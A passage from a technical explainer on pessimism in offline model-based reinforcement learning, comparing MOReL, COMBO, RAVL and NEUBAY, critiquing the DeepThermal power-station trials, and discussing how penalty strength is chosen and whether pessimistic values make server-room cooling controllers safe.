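value in the pessimistic model ≤ value on the plant + 2γ × r_max × α/(1 − γ)²

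where α is the largest model error among steps that count as known. With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.01, the pessimistic value can be at most 1.8 too high. With γ = 0.99 the margin is 198, which says nothing, because total rewards can only range from −100 to 100. The proof also requires a guarantee that every known step has an error of at most α. A threshold on disagreement provides no such guarantee.

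The pessimism reduces the return if the best policy needs to enter the unknown region. With γ = 0.9 and the same range of rewards, the bound on this loss is 18 if the best policy enters on the second step and 2.4 if it enters after 20 steps. Kidambi and colleagues proved that no offline method can do much better in the worst case, so part of this loss comes from the gaps in the logs, not from MOReL.

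Over 12 D4RL datasets, MOReL had an average score of 64, compared with 55 for CQL and 37 for MOPO. In separate tests on four robots, the policy's value in the pessimistic model never rose substantially above its value in the simulator that stood in for the plant. This is encouraging, but those datasets came from a partially trained policy on standard benchmarks, where learned models are often accurate.

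### When an ensemble agrees on a wrong answer

Suppose the predictions for 40% vary by only 0.2 around their average of 2. With λ = 1, the penalised reward is 1.8 and MOPO's controller runs at 40%. Only a λ above 10 would prevent this. MOReL would probably count the step as known and let the rollout continue.

Like the critics in a critic ensemble, these networks can all make the same mistake. For example, if the logged temperatures hardly change between fan speeds of 60% and 80%, every network may extend this pattern to 40%, where the cooling can no longer keep up. Using different starting weights adds no information about where the overheating begins. Changes to the plant cause the same problem. If a filter clogs after the logs end, the networks will still all predict how the room would behave with a clean filter.

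For its analysis of MOReL, *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines disagreement as the largest difference between any two models of a given type that fit the data. In practice, an ensemble of four networks gives only six pairs to compare, far fewer than the definition covers. Even the full comparison helps only if models of that type can represent the real plant.

Evidence on how well these measures track real errors is mixed. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, found that MOPO's measure predicted the model's error poorly on two tasks in which simulated robots had to go well beyond the logged behaviour. They did not test disagreement in the same way. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, tested disagreement on a mixture of expert and mediocre data for a simulated runner.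 Its rank correlation with error was 0.80, so larger disagreement usually meant a larger error. But the proofs need more than a good ranking, because even the largest estimate could be too small.

### COMBO: penalties without an uncertainty estimate

COMBO (conservative offline model-based policy optimization) keeps the rollouts but replaces the uncertainty estimate with a penalty on Q-values, much as CQL does. It minimises

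β × [average Q over rollouts − average Q over the logs] + ½ × Bellman error

and calculates the Bellman error on a mixture of both kinds of data. Unlike CQL, COMBO also lowers values in the unlogged states that its rollouts reach.

In a table with a separate cell for each value, the penalty on a state and action is

β × (share of rollouts − share of logs) / share of training mixture

Suppose half the training mixture comes from rollouts and half from the logs. A step that makes up 2% of the rollouts but never occurs in the logs makes up 1% of the mixture, so its value falls by 2β. A step that makes up 2% of the rollouts and 4% of the logs makes up 3% of the mixture, so its value rises by 0.67β. The calculation doesn't use the model's accuracy, so COMBO can penalise a rollout step even where the model is right, but it doesn't rely on the ensemble to detect where the model is wrong.

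Yu and colleagues proved that, for a large enough β, COMBO's average estimated value over the starting states is a lower bound on the true average. As with CQL, individual estimates may still be too high. Their guarantee of improvement over the behaviour policy also contains a term for the model's error, so a poor model can still weaken the guarantee even though COMBO does not use an uncertainty estimate.

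COMBO scored 5,309 on the jumping task, compared with 4,017 for MOPO and 741 for CQL. On Walker2d data from a half-trained policy, it scored 82 and MOPO scored 18. To choose COMBO's settings, the program tries several and keeps the one that gives imagined steps the lowest values relative to logged ones. A plant operator could do the same, because this rule uses only the logs and the rollouts and avoids the trial runs that offline learning is meant to make unnecessary.

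### DeepThermal: recommendations for coal-fired boilers

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) applied a learned model and reward penalties to coal-fired power stations. Modern units burn coal with an efficiency of 90% to 94%, and operators still set many of the controls from experience. According to Zhan and colleagues, a half-percent improvement in a 600-megawatt unit would save more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

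The dataset covers one to two years of operating records from each unit and excludes older ones because equipment wears and changes. Merging related readings from more than 800 sensors and about 100 controls left 100 to 170 state variables and 30 to 50 actions. Sampling every 20 to 30 seconds gave one to two million records. The reward weights combustion efficiency at 0.8 and lower emissions of nitrogen oxides at 0.2. Separate costs cover violations of limits on load, pressure and temperature.

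The combustion simulator is a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier readings. It has three blocks that follow the plant's structure. The first predicts the state of the coal mills, the second uses that result to predict the burner, and the third uses the burner prediction to predict the steam circuit. During training, Zhan and colleagues added noise to the inputs and increasingly fed the network its own predictions, to make it more robust to its own errors. It predicted more accurately than four standard forecasting methods. However, for four of the five methods, the published root-mean-square error is smaller than the mean absolute error, which is impossible for the same predictions. The root-mean-square column probably contains mean squared errors without the root.

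The learning algorithm, MORE (model-based offline RL with restrictive exploration), checks each simulated step in two ways. One check, the *sensitivity filter*, adds small random changes to the state and action and measures how much the simulator's output varies. MORE discards the step if this sensitivity exceeds a chosen percentile of the sensitivities found in the logs. The filter needs only one network, but it can miss a smooth error. For example, a simulator that wrongly predicted the same temperature at every low fan speed would have zero sensitivity there and pass.

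MORE then estimates how common each remaining step is in the logs, using a generative model of logged states and actions. If the density estimate p is at or above a threshold l, the reward stays the same. Below the threshold, it becomes

r / (1 + κ × (l − p))

With κ = 5, the value used in the benchmark tests, a step 0.2 below the threshold keeps half its reward, and a step that is 1 below keeps a sixth. The formula relies on rewards being positive, because dividing a negative reward makes it less bad. It is also gentler than MOPO's subtraction, because it never pushes a positive reward below zero. An unfamiliar step with a large enough predicted reward can still look better than a familiar one.

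The program trains on real records together with simulated steps, both penalised and unpenalised. It learns one set of Q-values for the reward and another for the costs, and adjusts a weight on the costs to keep them below a limit. On a benchmark running task, stricter sensitivity filtering worked better with data from a single policy, and looser filtering with varied data. The power-station trials did not compare versions with and without the filter or the penalty.

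Human operators carried out the recommended actions. A screen in the control room showed the current value of each control with the recommended value below it, coloured red if the difference was large and yellow if it was moderate. The designers planned to retrain the system every few months as the equipment changed.

### What the power-station trials can show

Four Chinese power stations installed DeepThermal. Zhan and colleagues give detailed results for six before-and-after tests at two of them:

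| Power station | Load | Largest gain in efficiency over the starting value |
|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 MW | 0.52% |
| Nanning | 290 MW | 0.31% |
| Nanning | 310 MW | 0.48% |
| Langfang | 200 MW | 0.65% |
| Langfang | 250 MW | 0.56% |
| Langfang | 300 MW | 0.51% |

The Nanning tests took 1 to 1.5 hours, and the longest test at Langfang took about two hours. The gains appear to be in percentage points. In the best test, efficiency rose from 93.34% to 93.99%.

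The gains in all six tests are weaker evidence than they appear, because each figure compares the first reading with the best later one. If efficiency fluctuated at random around a constant level, the best later reading would nearly always be higher than the first. With 60 independent readings, the first would be the highest in only one test out of 60. Readings a minute apart are not independent, so the bias is smaller than this suggests, but it always favours the new system.

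Other measurements make a real improvement plausible. In the best test, the exhaust gas temperature fell from 136.7 to 128.1 °C, so less heat was escaping up the chimney. However, engineers usually calculate boiler efficiency partly from exhaust temperature, so this drop is not independent confirmation.

None of the tests had a comparison period in which operators worked without the recommendations. Coal quality could have changed during the hour, or the operators could have paid closer attention because they knew a test was under way. The operators could also reject a bad recommendation, so the tests measured the combined performance of the operators and the program.

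The trials are reasonable evidence that operators could follow the advice for an hour or two at a given load without reported trouble, and weak evidence that following it raised efficiency by about half a percentage point. They don't show how much coal the system saves in a year or what it would recommend during a fault. A trial lasting several months, with operators shown the recommendations on randomly chosen days, would give a much better estimate of the savings. Microsoft's bandwidth trial also used random assignment.

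### The edge-of-reach problem

According to MOPO's theory, a perfect model is the ideal case. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned model with the benchmark's own simulator and leaving everything else the same, including the short rollouts. With no model error, the uncertainty penalties fell to zero, and performance collapsed on most datasets.

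The cause is that rollouts stop after a few steps in practice, while the theory covers rollouts of full length. A state is *edge-of-reach* if some policy can reach it on the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach it earlier. The program uses such a state's value as a target but never trains it, because no rollout includes an action taken there.

A small version of the server room has four states: A (cool), B (mild), C (warm) and D (overheated). In A, the controller can keep the room cool and earn a reward of 1, or slow the fan and move the room to B. In B and C, it can make the room one state cooler or hotter. Every move between states earns 0. Once the room reaches D, it stays there and the controller earns −7 at every step. The logs contain A and B, the model is perfect, and each rollout has two steps.

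Starting from B, a rollout can go to C and then to D. C causes no difficulty, because the rollout includes an action taken there. D appears only as the final state, so the program never receives the −7. The network still outputs a value for D, and suppose that value is 20. With γ = 0.9, the values become:

| State | In the logs? | Action taken there in a rollout? | Optimal value | Value with a guess of 20 for D |
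|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 10 | 14.6 |
| B | yes | yes | 9 | 16.2 |
| C | no | yes | 8.1 | 18 |
| D | no | never | −70 | 20 (the guess) |

The controller now heads straight for D, although every prediction the model made was correct. The cause is the same bootstrapping from an untrained value that caused extrapolation error, except that here the program lacks data on a state instead of an action. The values can again grow without limit.

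An imperfect model can hide the problem. If its uncertainty about the move from C to D led to a penalty of 10, that move would be worth −10 + 0.9 × 20 = 8. Cooling the room from C is worth 8.1, so the controller would cool the room instead. The penalty works here because edge-of-reach states tend to lie far from the logged data, where models are less certain. Improving the model shrinks the penalty and so removes this protection.

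### Evidence and a proposed repair

Sims and colleagues report results for MOBILE, which was then one of the best methods with an uncertainty penalty. With a perfect model, MOBILE, MOPO and other methods with such penalties reduce to the same procedure. Sims and colleagues proposed RAVL as the fix.

| Robot and source of data | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, perfect model |
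|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 107 | 17 | 102 |
| Hopper, training history | 104 | 72 | 101 |
| Hopper, half-trained and expert | 113 | 6 | 107 |
| Walker2d, half-trained policy | 88 | 7 | 101 |
| Walker2d, training history | 90 | 8 | 86 |
| Walker2d, half-trained and expert | 115 | 8 | 104 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained policy | 75 | 72 | 76 |
| HalfCheetah, training history | 72 | 72 | 77 |
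| HalfCheetah, half-trained and expert | 108 | 85 | 109 |

The collapse is severe on Walker2d and two of the three Hopper datasets, but there is almost no change on two of the HalfCheetah datasets. The paper's summary, "completely fail", is therefore too strong.

The problem also appears with learned models. Without a penalty, Q-values on one Walker2d dataset rose above 10¹⁰. With γ = 0.99, exaggerated rewards could explain this only if they were around 10⁸ per step, but the model's rewards averaged 3.96, the same as the true ones.

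The most direct evidence comes from a simpler task, in which a point moves around a plane. Training with a perfect model and ten-step rollouts failed, and the values grew without limit. Sims and colleagues then fixed the problem by supplying correct values only for the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training.

RAVL (reach-aware value learning) replaces the penalty on model uncertainty with an ensemble of critics, usually ten, and a term that keeps them from becoming too similar. The critics' estimates tend to differ at edge-of-reach states, where none of them has trained, so the lowest estimate is pessimistic there. Elsewhere, the model rollouts include the policy's own actions, so the policy can move further from the logged behaviour than it could with the same critics and no model.

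With learned models, RAVL scored about as well as the best earlier methods. It still depends on disagreement, but between critics instead of models. Sims and colleagues caution that D4RL's learned models are unusually accurate. For a plant with a poor model, where prediction errors may matter as much as edge-of-reach states, they suggest combining RAVL with an uncertainty penalty.

One objection to the experiment is that nobody with a perfect model would stop after five steps. The result is more useful for explaining what the penalties had been doing than for predicting what would happen with perfect models. That explanation is incomplete, since the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's critics was only 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets.

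The result may not apply equally to every method in this section. Kidambi and colleagues trained MOReL's policy with a different algorithm from the one Sims and colleagues tested. COMBO's and DeepThermal's penalties depend on how often steps occur in the logs, so they would not vanish with a perfect model. It is unknown whether they would be large enough to prevent the collapse.

### Longer rollouts

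*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes a dilemma in choosing rollout length, since short rollouts accumulate errors from bootstrapping and long ones accumulate errors from the model.

Ni and colleagues extended the analysis by Sims and colleagues and chose long rollouts. Their method, NEUBAY, has no uncertainty penalty and trains the policy to do well on average across an ensemble of 100 models. It stops a rollout when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the logs. It then uses the estimated value of the final state, whereas MOReL uses a large negative value. The estimate may be wrong, but discounting reduces its effect more in longer rollouts. With γ = 0.99, it has a weight of 95% after 5 steps and 8% after 256.

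NEUBAY's rollouts often ran for 64 to 512 steps. Stricter limits on disagreement shortened them, and the average score on 12 D4RL datasets fell from 80 to as low as 23. With the strictest limit, 16 datasets in the wider study had scores near zero and severe overestimates. These results strongly support the view that short rollouts are dangerous without some other form of pessimism, even when the model is imperfect.

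Long rollouts demand much more of a plant model. In a server room with readings every five minutes, 256 steps cover about 21 hours. The model would have to stay accurate through changes in weather and computing load, which the cooling controller does not determine.

NEUBAY was also weakest on data with narrow coverage and medium quality, which is the kind plants tend to have. It was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 such datasets. On one such dataset, from a half-trained Hopper policy, adding an uncertainty penalty raised NEUBAY's score from 54 to 106. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring such penalties where safety is critical. They also tuned two settings for each dataset by running the finished policies in the real environment. This is common in benchmark studies but impractical for a plant.

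## What pessimism guarantees and how its strength is chosen

Most theory about pessimism concerns a simpler rule than any of the methods described so far. For each action, the program takes the average logged reward and subtracts a penalty, which is smaller when the log has more entries for that action. Statisticians call the result a *lower confidence bound*, because the action's true average reward is unlikely to be below it if the penalty is large enough. The program then chooses the action with the highest bound.

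### Two settings for a chiller

Suppose operators have run a chiller at its standard setting 10,000 times and at a rare setting 4 times. The penalty for each setting is 1 divided by the square root of its number of trials.

| Setting | Trials | Average reward | Penalty | Lower confidence bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10,000 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| Rare | 4 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The rule picks the standard setting, although the rare one has the higher average.

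An average over four trials deserves this much suspicion mainly because real logs contain many rare actions, and a program that chooses by average reward picks the one with the luckiest results. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) illustrate this in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* with random rewards that have a standard deviation of 1. Under that assumption, a setting whose true average is 0 has a 3.6% chance of averaging 0.90 or more over four trials. If the logs contain 50 such settings, there is an 84% chance that at least one will average that high.

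More data on the best action does not fix this. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* that choosing the action with the highest average logged reward can lower the expected reward by almost 0.3 per decision, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the best action makes up more than 90% of the logs.

The penalty in the table is too small for a plant with 50 rare settings, because one of the worthless ones would still have the highest bound 35% of the time. Tripling it reduces that chance to less than 1 in 2,000. Rashidinejad and colleagues therefore use a penalty that grows with the number of actions, A:

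penalty = √(ln(2A/δ) / (2n))

Here n is the number of trials and δ is the accepted chance that at least one of the bounds is wrong. An action with no trials gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1, which in practice rules it out.

The rule can also reject a better setting. If the rare setting's true average is 0.90, the controller gives up 0.20 at every step. Another 19 trials with the same average would raise that setting's bound above 0.69, but the program cannot run them during training, and the finished controller won't run them because it never chooses that setting.

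### The coverage theorems

For a single decision, if the penalties cover the errors, the loss is at most twice the penalty of the best action. The chosen action's true average is at least its bound, which is at least as high as the best action's bound because the rule picks the action with the highest bound. The best action's bound is at most two penalties below its true average, because the logged average may be too low by one penalty and the rule subtracts another. For the chiller, the loss is at most 0.02 if the standard setting is best and 1.0 if the rare one is.

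Jin and colleagues extended this to sequences of H steps. Their program works backwards from the last step and subtracts a penalty Γ (gamma, in capital form) from every estimated Q-value. If Γ is at least as large as the error in the training target for every state and action, then

loss ≤ 2 × sum over steps of the average Γ(s, a) along the best policy's path

This formula does not include the penalties of any other actions. Without pessimism, a program's performance also depends on errors along its own path, which it may have taken because of an overestimate. With pessimism, the logs can be full of poor operation and cover most of the plant badly, as long as they cover what the best policy would do. The learned policy can then be much better than the operators were on average.

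Rashidinejad and colleagues express the same idea as a single number, the *single-policy coverage coefficient* C\*. It is the smallest number for which

(share of time the best policy spends on s, a) ≤ C\* × (share of the logs on s, a)

for every state and action. In the server room, C\* is 2 if the best fan speed makes up half the logs, 50 if it makes up 2%, and infinite if nobody ever used it. For a plant with S states and N log entries, leaving out constants and logarithms,

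average loss ≤ √(S × C\* / ((1 − γ)⁵ × N))

Reaching the same bound therefore takes 25 times as many log entries when the best speed makes up 2% of the logs as when it makes up half. C\* has to cover only one policy, unlike the coefficient in the bound by Kumar and colleagues described earlier, which had to cover every policy the program might consider.

That one policy need not be the best possible, because Rashidinejad and colleagues' argument works for any comparison policy. The program therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the logs cover thoroughly. If the logs come from a single fixed controller, that controller may be the only such policy, and the theorem then guarantees little more than that the program won't do much worse than the controller.

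Jin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do without coverage in the worst case. For any algorithm, there is some plant and some set of logs on which the loss is at least a constant times the uncertainty along the best policy's path. This lower bound matches their upper bound except for a scaling factor, which is large. For the server room, with four fan speeds, rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and episodes of 20 steps, the upper bound becomes meaningful only after about half a million recorded episodes, if the unspecified constant in the proof is 1.

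Later work reduced the penalties. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) improved Rashidinejad and colleagues' bound by a factor of H for plants with finitely many states. *Near-optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Representation* (2022) found Jin and colleagues' penalty "overly pessimistic" and got better results in simulation with a smaller penalty that accounts for how random each step is. Even this version outperformed methods without pessimism only when the sample was large. This is hard to reconcile with the usual advice to be most pessimistic when data are scarce, since a penalty estimated from few entries is itself unreliable.

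### Conditions a plant may not meet

The theorems guarantee little where the logs have gaps. If the best policy passes through states the operators never visited, the penalties there are at their maximum, and the bound may exceed the largest possible loss. The same happens if the plant starts in such a state, because every policy's path then begins with a large penalty. Rashidinejad and colleagues' analysis of one-step decisions includes a separate term for states in which nobody logged the best action, and no choice of penalty removes it.

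Jin and colleagues also assume that the new controller will face the same process that generated the logged rewards and next states, an assumption they call *compliance*. A clogged filter, a replaced pump or a new tenant breaks this assumption, but the penalty does not grow in response because it depends on counts in the old logs. Compliance also requires that the outcome depend only on the recorded state and action, so the loading-bay door that no sensor recorded in the earlier example would violate it too.

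Adding logs from after the change has limited benefit. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analysed Jin and colleagues' algorithm on logs pooled from several environments, without labels to tell them apart. The learned policy converges to the best one for the average environment. If a fan should run at 60% with a clean filter and 80% with a clogged one, the best speed on average might be 70%, which is too fast for the clean filter and too slow for the clogged one.

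### Is the worst case the right standard?

Jin and colleagues call pessimism optimal because it minimises the worst-case loss, up to that scaling factor. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) showed that, for one-step decisions, no algorithm comes close to the best achievable loss on every problem. A method that does better on some plants must do worse on others, so preferring pessimism means giving more weight to the plants where it does better.

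A Bayesian would instead weight each possible plant by its probability given the logs and prior knowledge. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proved that, for one-step decisions judged this way, choosing the action with the highest expected reward is at least as good as any fixed alternative, including the pessimistic choice.

Maximizing expected reward can still be cautious, because the expected reward already includes the prior. Suppose that before seeing any data, an engineer expects chiller settings to average 0.5, and that single rewards again have a standard deviation of 1. If the engineer thinks settings typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.25, four trials averaging 0.90 raise the expected reward of the rare setting only to 0.58, and the standard setting remains the better choice. If the engineer thinks they differ by about 1, the expected reward is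 0.82 and the rare setting is the better choice. A Bayesian doesn't set a penalty but has to choose a prior, and with only four trials the prior determines which setting is chosen.

### Policies that adapt in operation

The more important Bayesian objection is that a policy need not be fixed. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, give the example of a driver whose logs mostly cover main roads, with a few trips through side streets that may be quicker. A pessimistic policy stays on the main roads, while an adaptive policy tries a side street and turns back if the traffic is bad. They proved that the best fixed policy, however pessimistic, can do far worse than the best adaptive one.

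In the chiller example, the gain comes from being able to change settings as results come in. Suppose that after the four trials, the operators think the rare setting's true average is equally likely to be 0.90 or 0.40. Its expected average is 0.65, so if they had to commit to one setting, they would choose the standard one at 0.70 even if they ignored risk. An adaptive controller could instead use the rare setting for 100 steps and drop it if the average is below 0.65. Over 10,000 steps, it would gain about 2,000 over the standard setting if the rare setting is good and lose about 50 if it is bad, for an average gain of about 970.

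Ghosh and colleagues train an ensemble of value networks and a policy that takes a weight for each network as an extra input. During operation, their program lowers the weights of networks whose predictions disagree with what has just happened. After training on 1,000 mazes, it succeeded 79% of the time on new mazes, compared with 75% for a pessimistic version. After training on 200, it succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 23%. The difference after 1,000 mazes is no larger than the variation between training runs. On the D4RL tasks, they call the improvement "relatively minor" and suggest that those tasks seldom leave several distinct possibilities to choose between.

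NEUBAY, the method without an uncertainty penalty described in the previous section, is a more recent attempt. Ni and colleagues first tested the idea on a choice between two actions. The logs contained only one of them, which had an average reward of 0.5. A policy trained with a large enough penalty always took the logged action. The adaptive policy briefly tried the other action, losing a little reward when it was worse and gaining a lot when it was better. NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of 33 benchmark datasets, though only 3 of those leads were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets with low-quality data.

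*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues that when a policy will keep learning after installation, training should preserve its ability to explore and correct itself. A strongly conservative policy gives some actions almost no probability, so later learning may never rediscover them. The paper also argues that conservative policies can be brittle in states missing from the logs, because training has given them little practice there.

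The same paper acknowledges two replies in defence of pessimism. First, removing the penalties brings back overestimated values, and preventing this by other means is still an open problem. Second, in high-stakes settings, staying close to recorded behaviour is consistent with what safety requires. In the chiller example, if the bad version of the rare setting trips the plant at a cost of 5,000, the experiment instead loses about 1,500 on average. An adaptive program could account for this only if its models included the trip, and logs from cautious operation rarely record one.

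For infrastructure, the case for adapting is good when a trial does little harm, can be reversed and shows its effect quickly, such as a slightly different fan speed in an office, but poor when one bad command can cause an outage. Ni, Jain and colleagues accept that some conservatism may remain necessary, so much of the disagreement is about how strong it should be.

### No single strength suits all logs

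If we multiply the penalties in the chiller table by a strength k, the rule chooses the rare setting when k is below 0.41 and the standard setting when it is above. Every method in the earlier sections has a number like k, such as α in conservative Q-learning or the weight on the copying term in Zhan and colleagues' data-centre controller.

Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no single strength is best for all logs when there is only one state. As k grows, the rule turns into choosing the most common action. This works very well if the operators usually chose correctly. If the best action makes up two-thirds of the logs, for example, 100 entries are enough to bring the expected loss below 0.003. If the best action makes up less than half, the rule can fail completely, and a smaller penalty is better. Choosing the strength therefore requires knowing which case applies, and an operator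 who knew that would have little need for the program. For one-step decisions with two or more states, one formula for the penalty is close to optimal in both cases, because the worst-case loss then comes mainly from states with missing data.

Experiments show how much the setting matters. Ni and colleagues added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY and varied its weight, with these average scores:

| Penalty weight | 12 D4RL walking and running datasets | 9 NeoRL datasets | 4 mazes |
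|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 12.0 |

The comparison favours a weight of zero, because the researchers had tuned the other settings without a penalty. The averages also hide opposite effects. A penalty greatly improved results on three datasets, but each needed a different weight.

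### Scoring a policy from the logs

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) object in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* that researchers often do not report the trial runs they use to choose settings such as the strength of pessimism. An operator who cannot make such runs has only the logs. In ordinary prediction, an engineer would test on data set aside for that purpose, but here those data show only what followed the old controller's actions, not what would follow the new one's.

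*Off-policy evaluation* tries to estimate this from the logs. One approach, fitted Q evaluation, trains a Q-network for a fixed candidate policy π:

Q(s, a) ← r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′))

The update has no maximum, so it does not select for overestimates. But if π(s′) is an untried action, the target still depends on a value that no logged data supports. In the server room, a controller that always runs the fan at 70% correctly scores 10. One that always runs it at 40% scores whatever the network outputs for 40%, which was 13 in the earlier example, although its actual total is −70. Picking the controller with the higher score would therefore overheat the servers. A pessimistic evaluation would help, but someone would then have to choose how pessimistic to make it.

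Another approach uses *importance weights*. It keeps the logged rewards and gives each recorded sequence a weight equal to the product, over its steps, of

(probability that the candidate takes the logged action) / (probability that the behaviour policy took it)

If operators chose 70% at random half the time, one ten-step sequence in 1,024 matches the candidate that always runs at 70%, and the estimate counts that sequence 1,024 times. If they chose it 2% of the time, about one sequence in 10¹⁷ matches. No sequence matches the 40% controller, so its estimated total is 0, which is again far better than its true total. With logs from a fixed rule, this method can evaluate only that rule.

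Fellows and colleagues add some practical objections. Evaluation methods have their own settings, which researchers generally tune with live data. Many methods report confidence intervals, but these rely on modelling assumptions and do not reliably show when the logs are insufficient. The main earlier study of choosing settings by fitted Q evaluation found large overestimates in several domains.

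### Ways to choose the strength

The simplest way to choose the strength of pessimism is to pick the policy with the highest value according to the critic. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) trained controllers that hold buses at stops to keep the gaps between them even, using records of buses that ran without such control. It trained policies with many different settings, ranked them by the critic's average value at the end of training, and then tested each in 100 simulated episodes. When used to set pessimism, this ranking is biased toward weaker pessimism, which gives higher values whether or not the policy is better. In the server room, it would rank the uncorrected program, which values its choice of 40% at 13, above conservative Q-learning, which values its correct choice of 70% at 8.1. The ranking makes more sense for comparing policies trained with the same strength of pessimism.

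SOReL, a method from Fellows and colleagues, instead trains an ensemble of plant models and a policy that adapts to whichever model it appears to be running in. The median total reward over simulated runs serves as the forecast of real performance, and the spread of those totals indicates how reliable the forecast is. They tune the models using the *posterior information loss*, the expected KL divergence between the models' predictions and the real plant's behaviour. They estimate this quantity from the logs and prove that it limits the policy's loss. A companion method, TOReL, uses similar scores to choose settings for other algorithms, including implicit Q-learning.

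On simulated robots, SOReL's forecasts had less than a quarter of the average error of fitted Q evaluation, and TOReL chose settings about as well as a procedure that used live trials. This approach is the most promising of the purely offline procedures. As with other ensembles, though, a mistake shared by all the models would distort the forecast without widening its spread.

Other procedures allow a few live trials. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes several. One tests the finished policies and gives more trials to those that look promising. Another first checks an evaluation method against policies of known quality. The paper also cites a study in which Kurenkov and Kolesnikov tracked how each algorithm's score depends on the number of trial runs allowed, and concluded that plain copying outperformed all the other methods they compared. An operator who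 can run only a handful of trials should therefore include a copy of the old controller among the candidates.

Microsoft used a cautious version of this approach when it shortlisted bandwidth estimators because they were close to the old filter. Ni, Jain and colleagues note that some methods also let the user change how conservative the policy is after training. An operator could then start close to the old controller's behaviour and relax the constraint in small steps. Each step is still an experiment on the plant, but the operator can decide how large it is and when to go back.

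## Whether pessimistic values make operation safe

An engineer who calls a cooling controller conservative usually means that it keeps the room well below its temperature limit. In conservative Q-learning (CQL), the word refers to low value estimates for actions with little supporting data. A controller can have either property without the other.

### Low estimates and cool rooms

In the server-room example, the operators have run the fans at 60, 70 and 80%, but never at 40%, which would overheat the servers, or at 100%, which would only waste electricity. A penalty based on the amount of data lowers the values of both untried speeds equally, because neither appears in the logs. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly recorded regions even if their true value might be high. On a hot afternoon, such a policy would avoid 100% even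 though it may be the safest speed available.

Pessimism barely penalizes a dangerous action that appears often in the data. Suppose the operators let the room run two degrees above its limit every summer afternoon to save power. After a few years the logs would contain thousands of such steps, and the program could estimate their value accurately. The reward would determine whether the new controller also exceeded the limit.

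The reward that Zhan and colleagues wrote for their data-centre controller trades temperature against energy. For each sensor in the cold aisles, which supply air to the servers, it subtracts a weight times

ln(1 + exp(temperature − limit))

This term is 0.05 at three degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 1.31 at one degree above it. The penalty for breaking the limit is therefore finite, and a large enough energy saving can outweigh it. Suppose slowing one fan from 80% to 70% warms one aisle from half a degree below the limit to half a degree above. The temperature term rises by 0.5, while the fan term, the cube of the speed, falls by 0.512 − 0.343 = 0.169. If the weight on fan power is more than about three times the weight on temperature, the controller receives a higher reward by breaking the limit. This can happen even if every Q-value is correct, in which case there is no extrapolation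 error for pessimism to remove.

The theoretical guarantees have the same gap, because a lower bound on a policy's total reward can hold despite an hour of overheating if savings at other times make up for it.

Safety therefore depends heavily on the weights in the reward. Zhan and colleagues set each weight to 1 divided by the average of its term in the logs, which makes the temperature penalty steep wherever the old controller was cautious. If a room had one sensor that normally read three degrees below the limit, the weighted penalty would average 1 and rise to about 14 at the limit, while stopping the fan altogether would remove a penalty of only 1. This protection comes from the old controller's caution, which made the temperature weight large. It is weaker for local hot spots, because with 20 such sensors, one drifting up to the limit would add only 0.66 to the penalty.

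### Two rooms in a commercial data centre

Few studies test learned cooling controllers on real equipment. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of data-centre control and found that 18 used simulation alone and 5 used physical hardware or a working facility. The counts are approximate because one person classified the studies from their abstracts. Zhan and colleagues tested their controller on real equipment during 2024, in two rooms of a large Chinese data centre that serve a video-sharing website.

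The logs covered 20 months for room A, about 180,000 samples at five-minute intervals, and 15 months for room B, about 140,000 samples. The existing controllers used PID (proportional-integral-derivative) control, which corrects a command based on the present error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. Operators seldom changed the controllers' temperature settings, which helps to explain the logs' narrow coverage.

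To make better use of such data, Zhan and colleagues first trained a model of how heat moves through the room. It is a graph neural network, whose connections follow the layout of the room: each sensor is linked to nearby sensors and to the coolers that affect it. The network compresses the readings and commands into a short internal description, z. One part of the model, f, predicts how z will change over the next step. Another part, g, starts from the later state and predicts the change back to the earlier one. Training penalises any mismatch:

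(f(z, action) + g(z + f(z, action), action))²

If f predicts a rise of 0.5 and g predicts a fall of 0.5 on the way back, the penalty is zero. If g predicts a fall of only 0.3, the penalty is 0.04. Zhan and colleagues call this *time-reversal symmetry*, after the principle that the basic laws of physics work equally well backwards. The name is broader than the formula, which only requires two descriptions of the same step to agree and does not require heat in a real room to flow from cold to hot. This agreement is a useful check on a model trained with little data.

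The policy then maximises the average over the logs of

λ × Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² − mismatch at (s, π(s))

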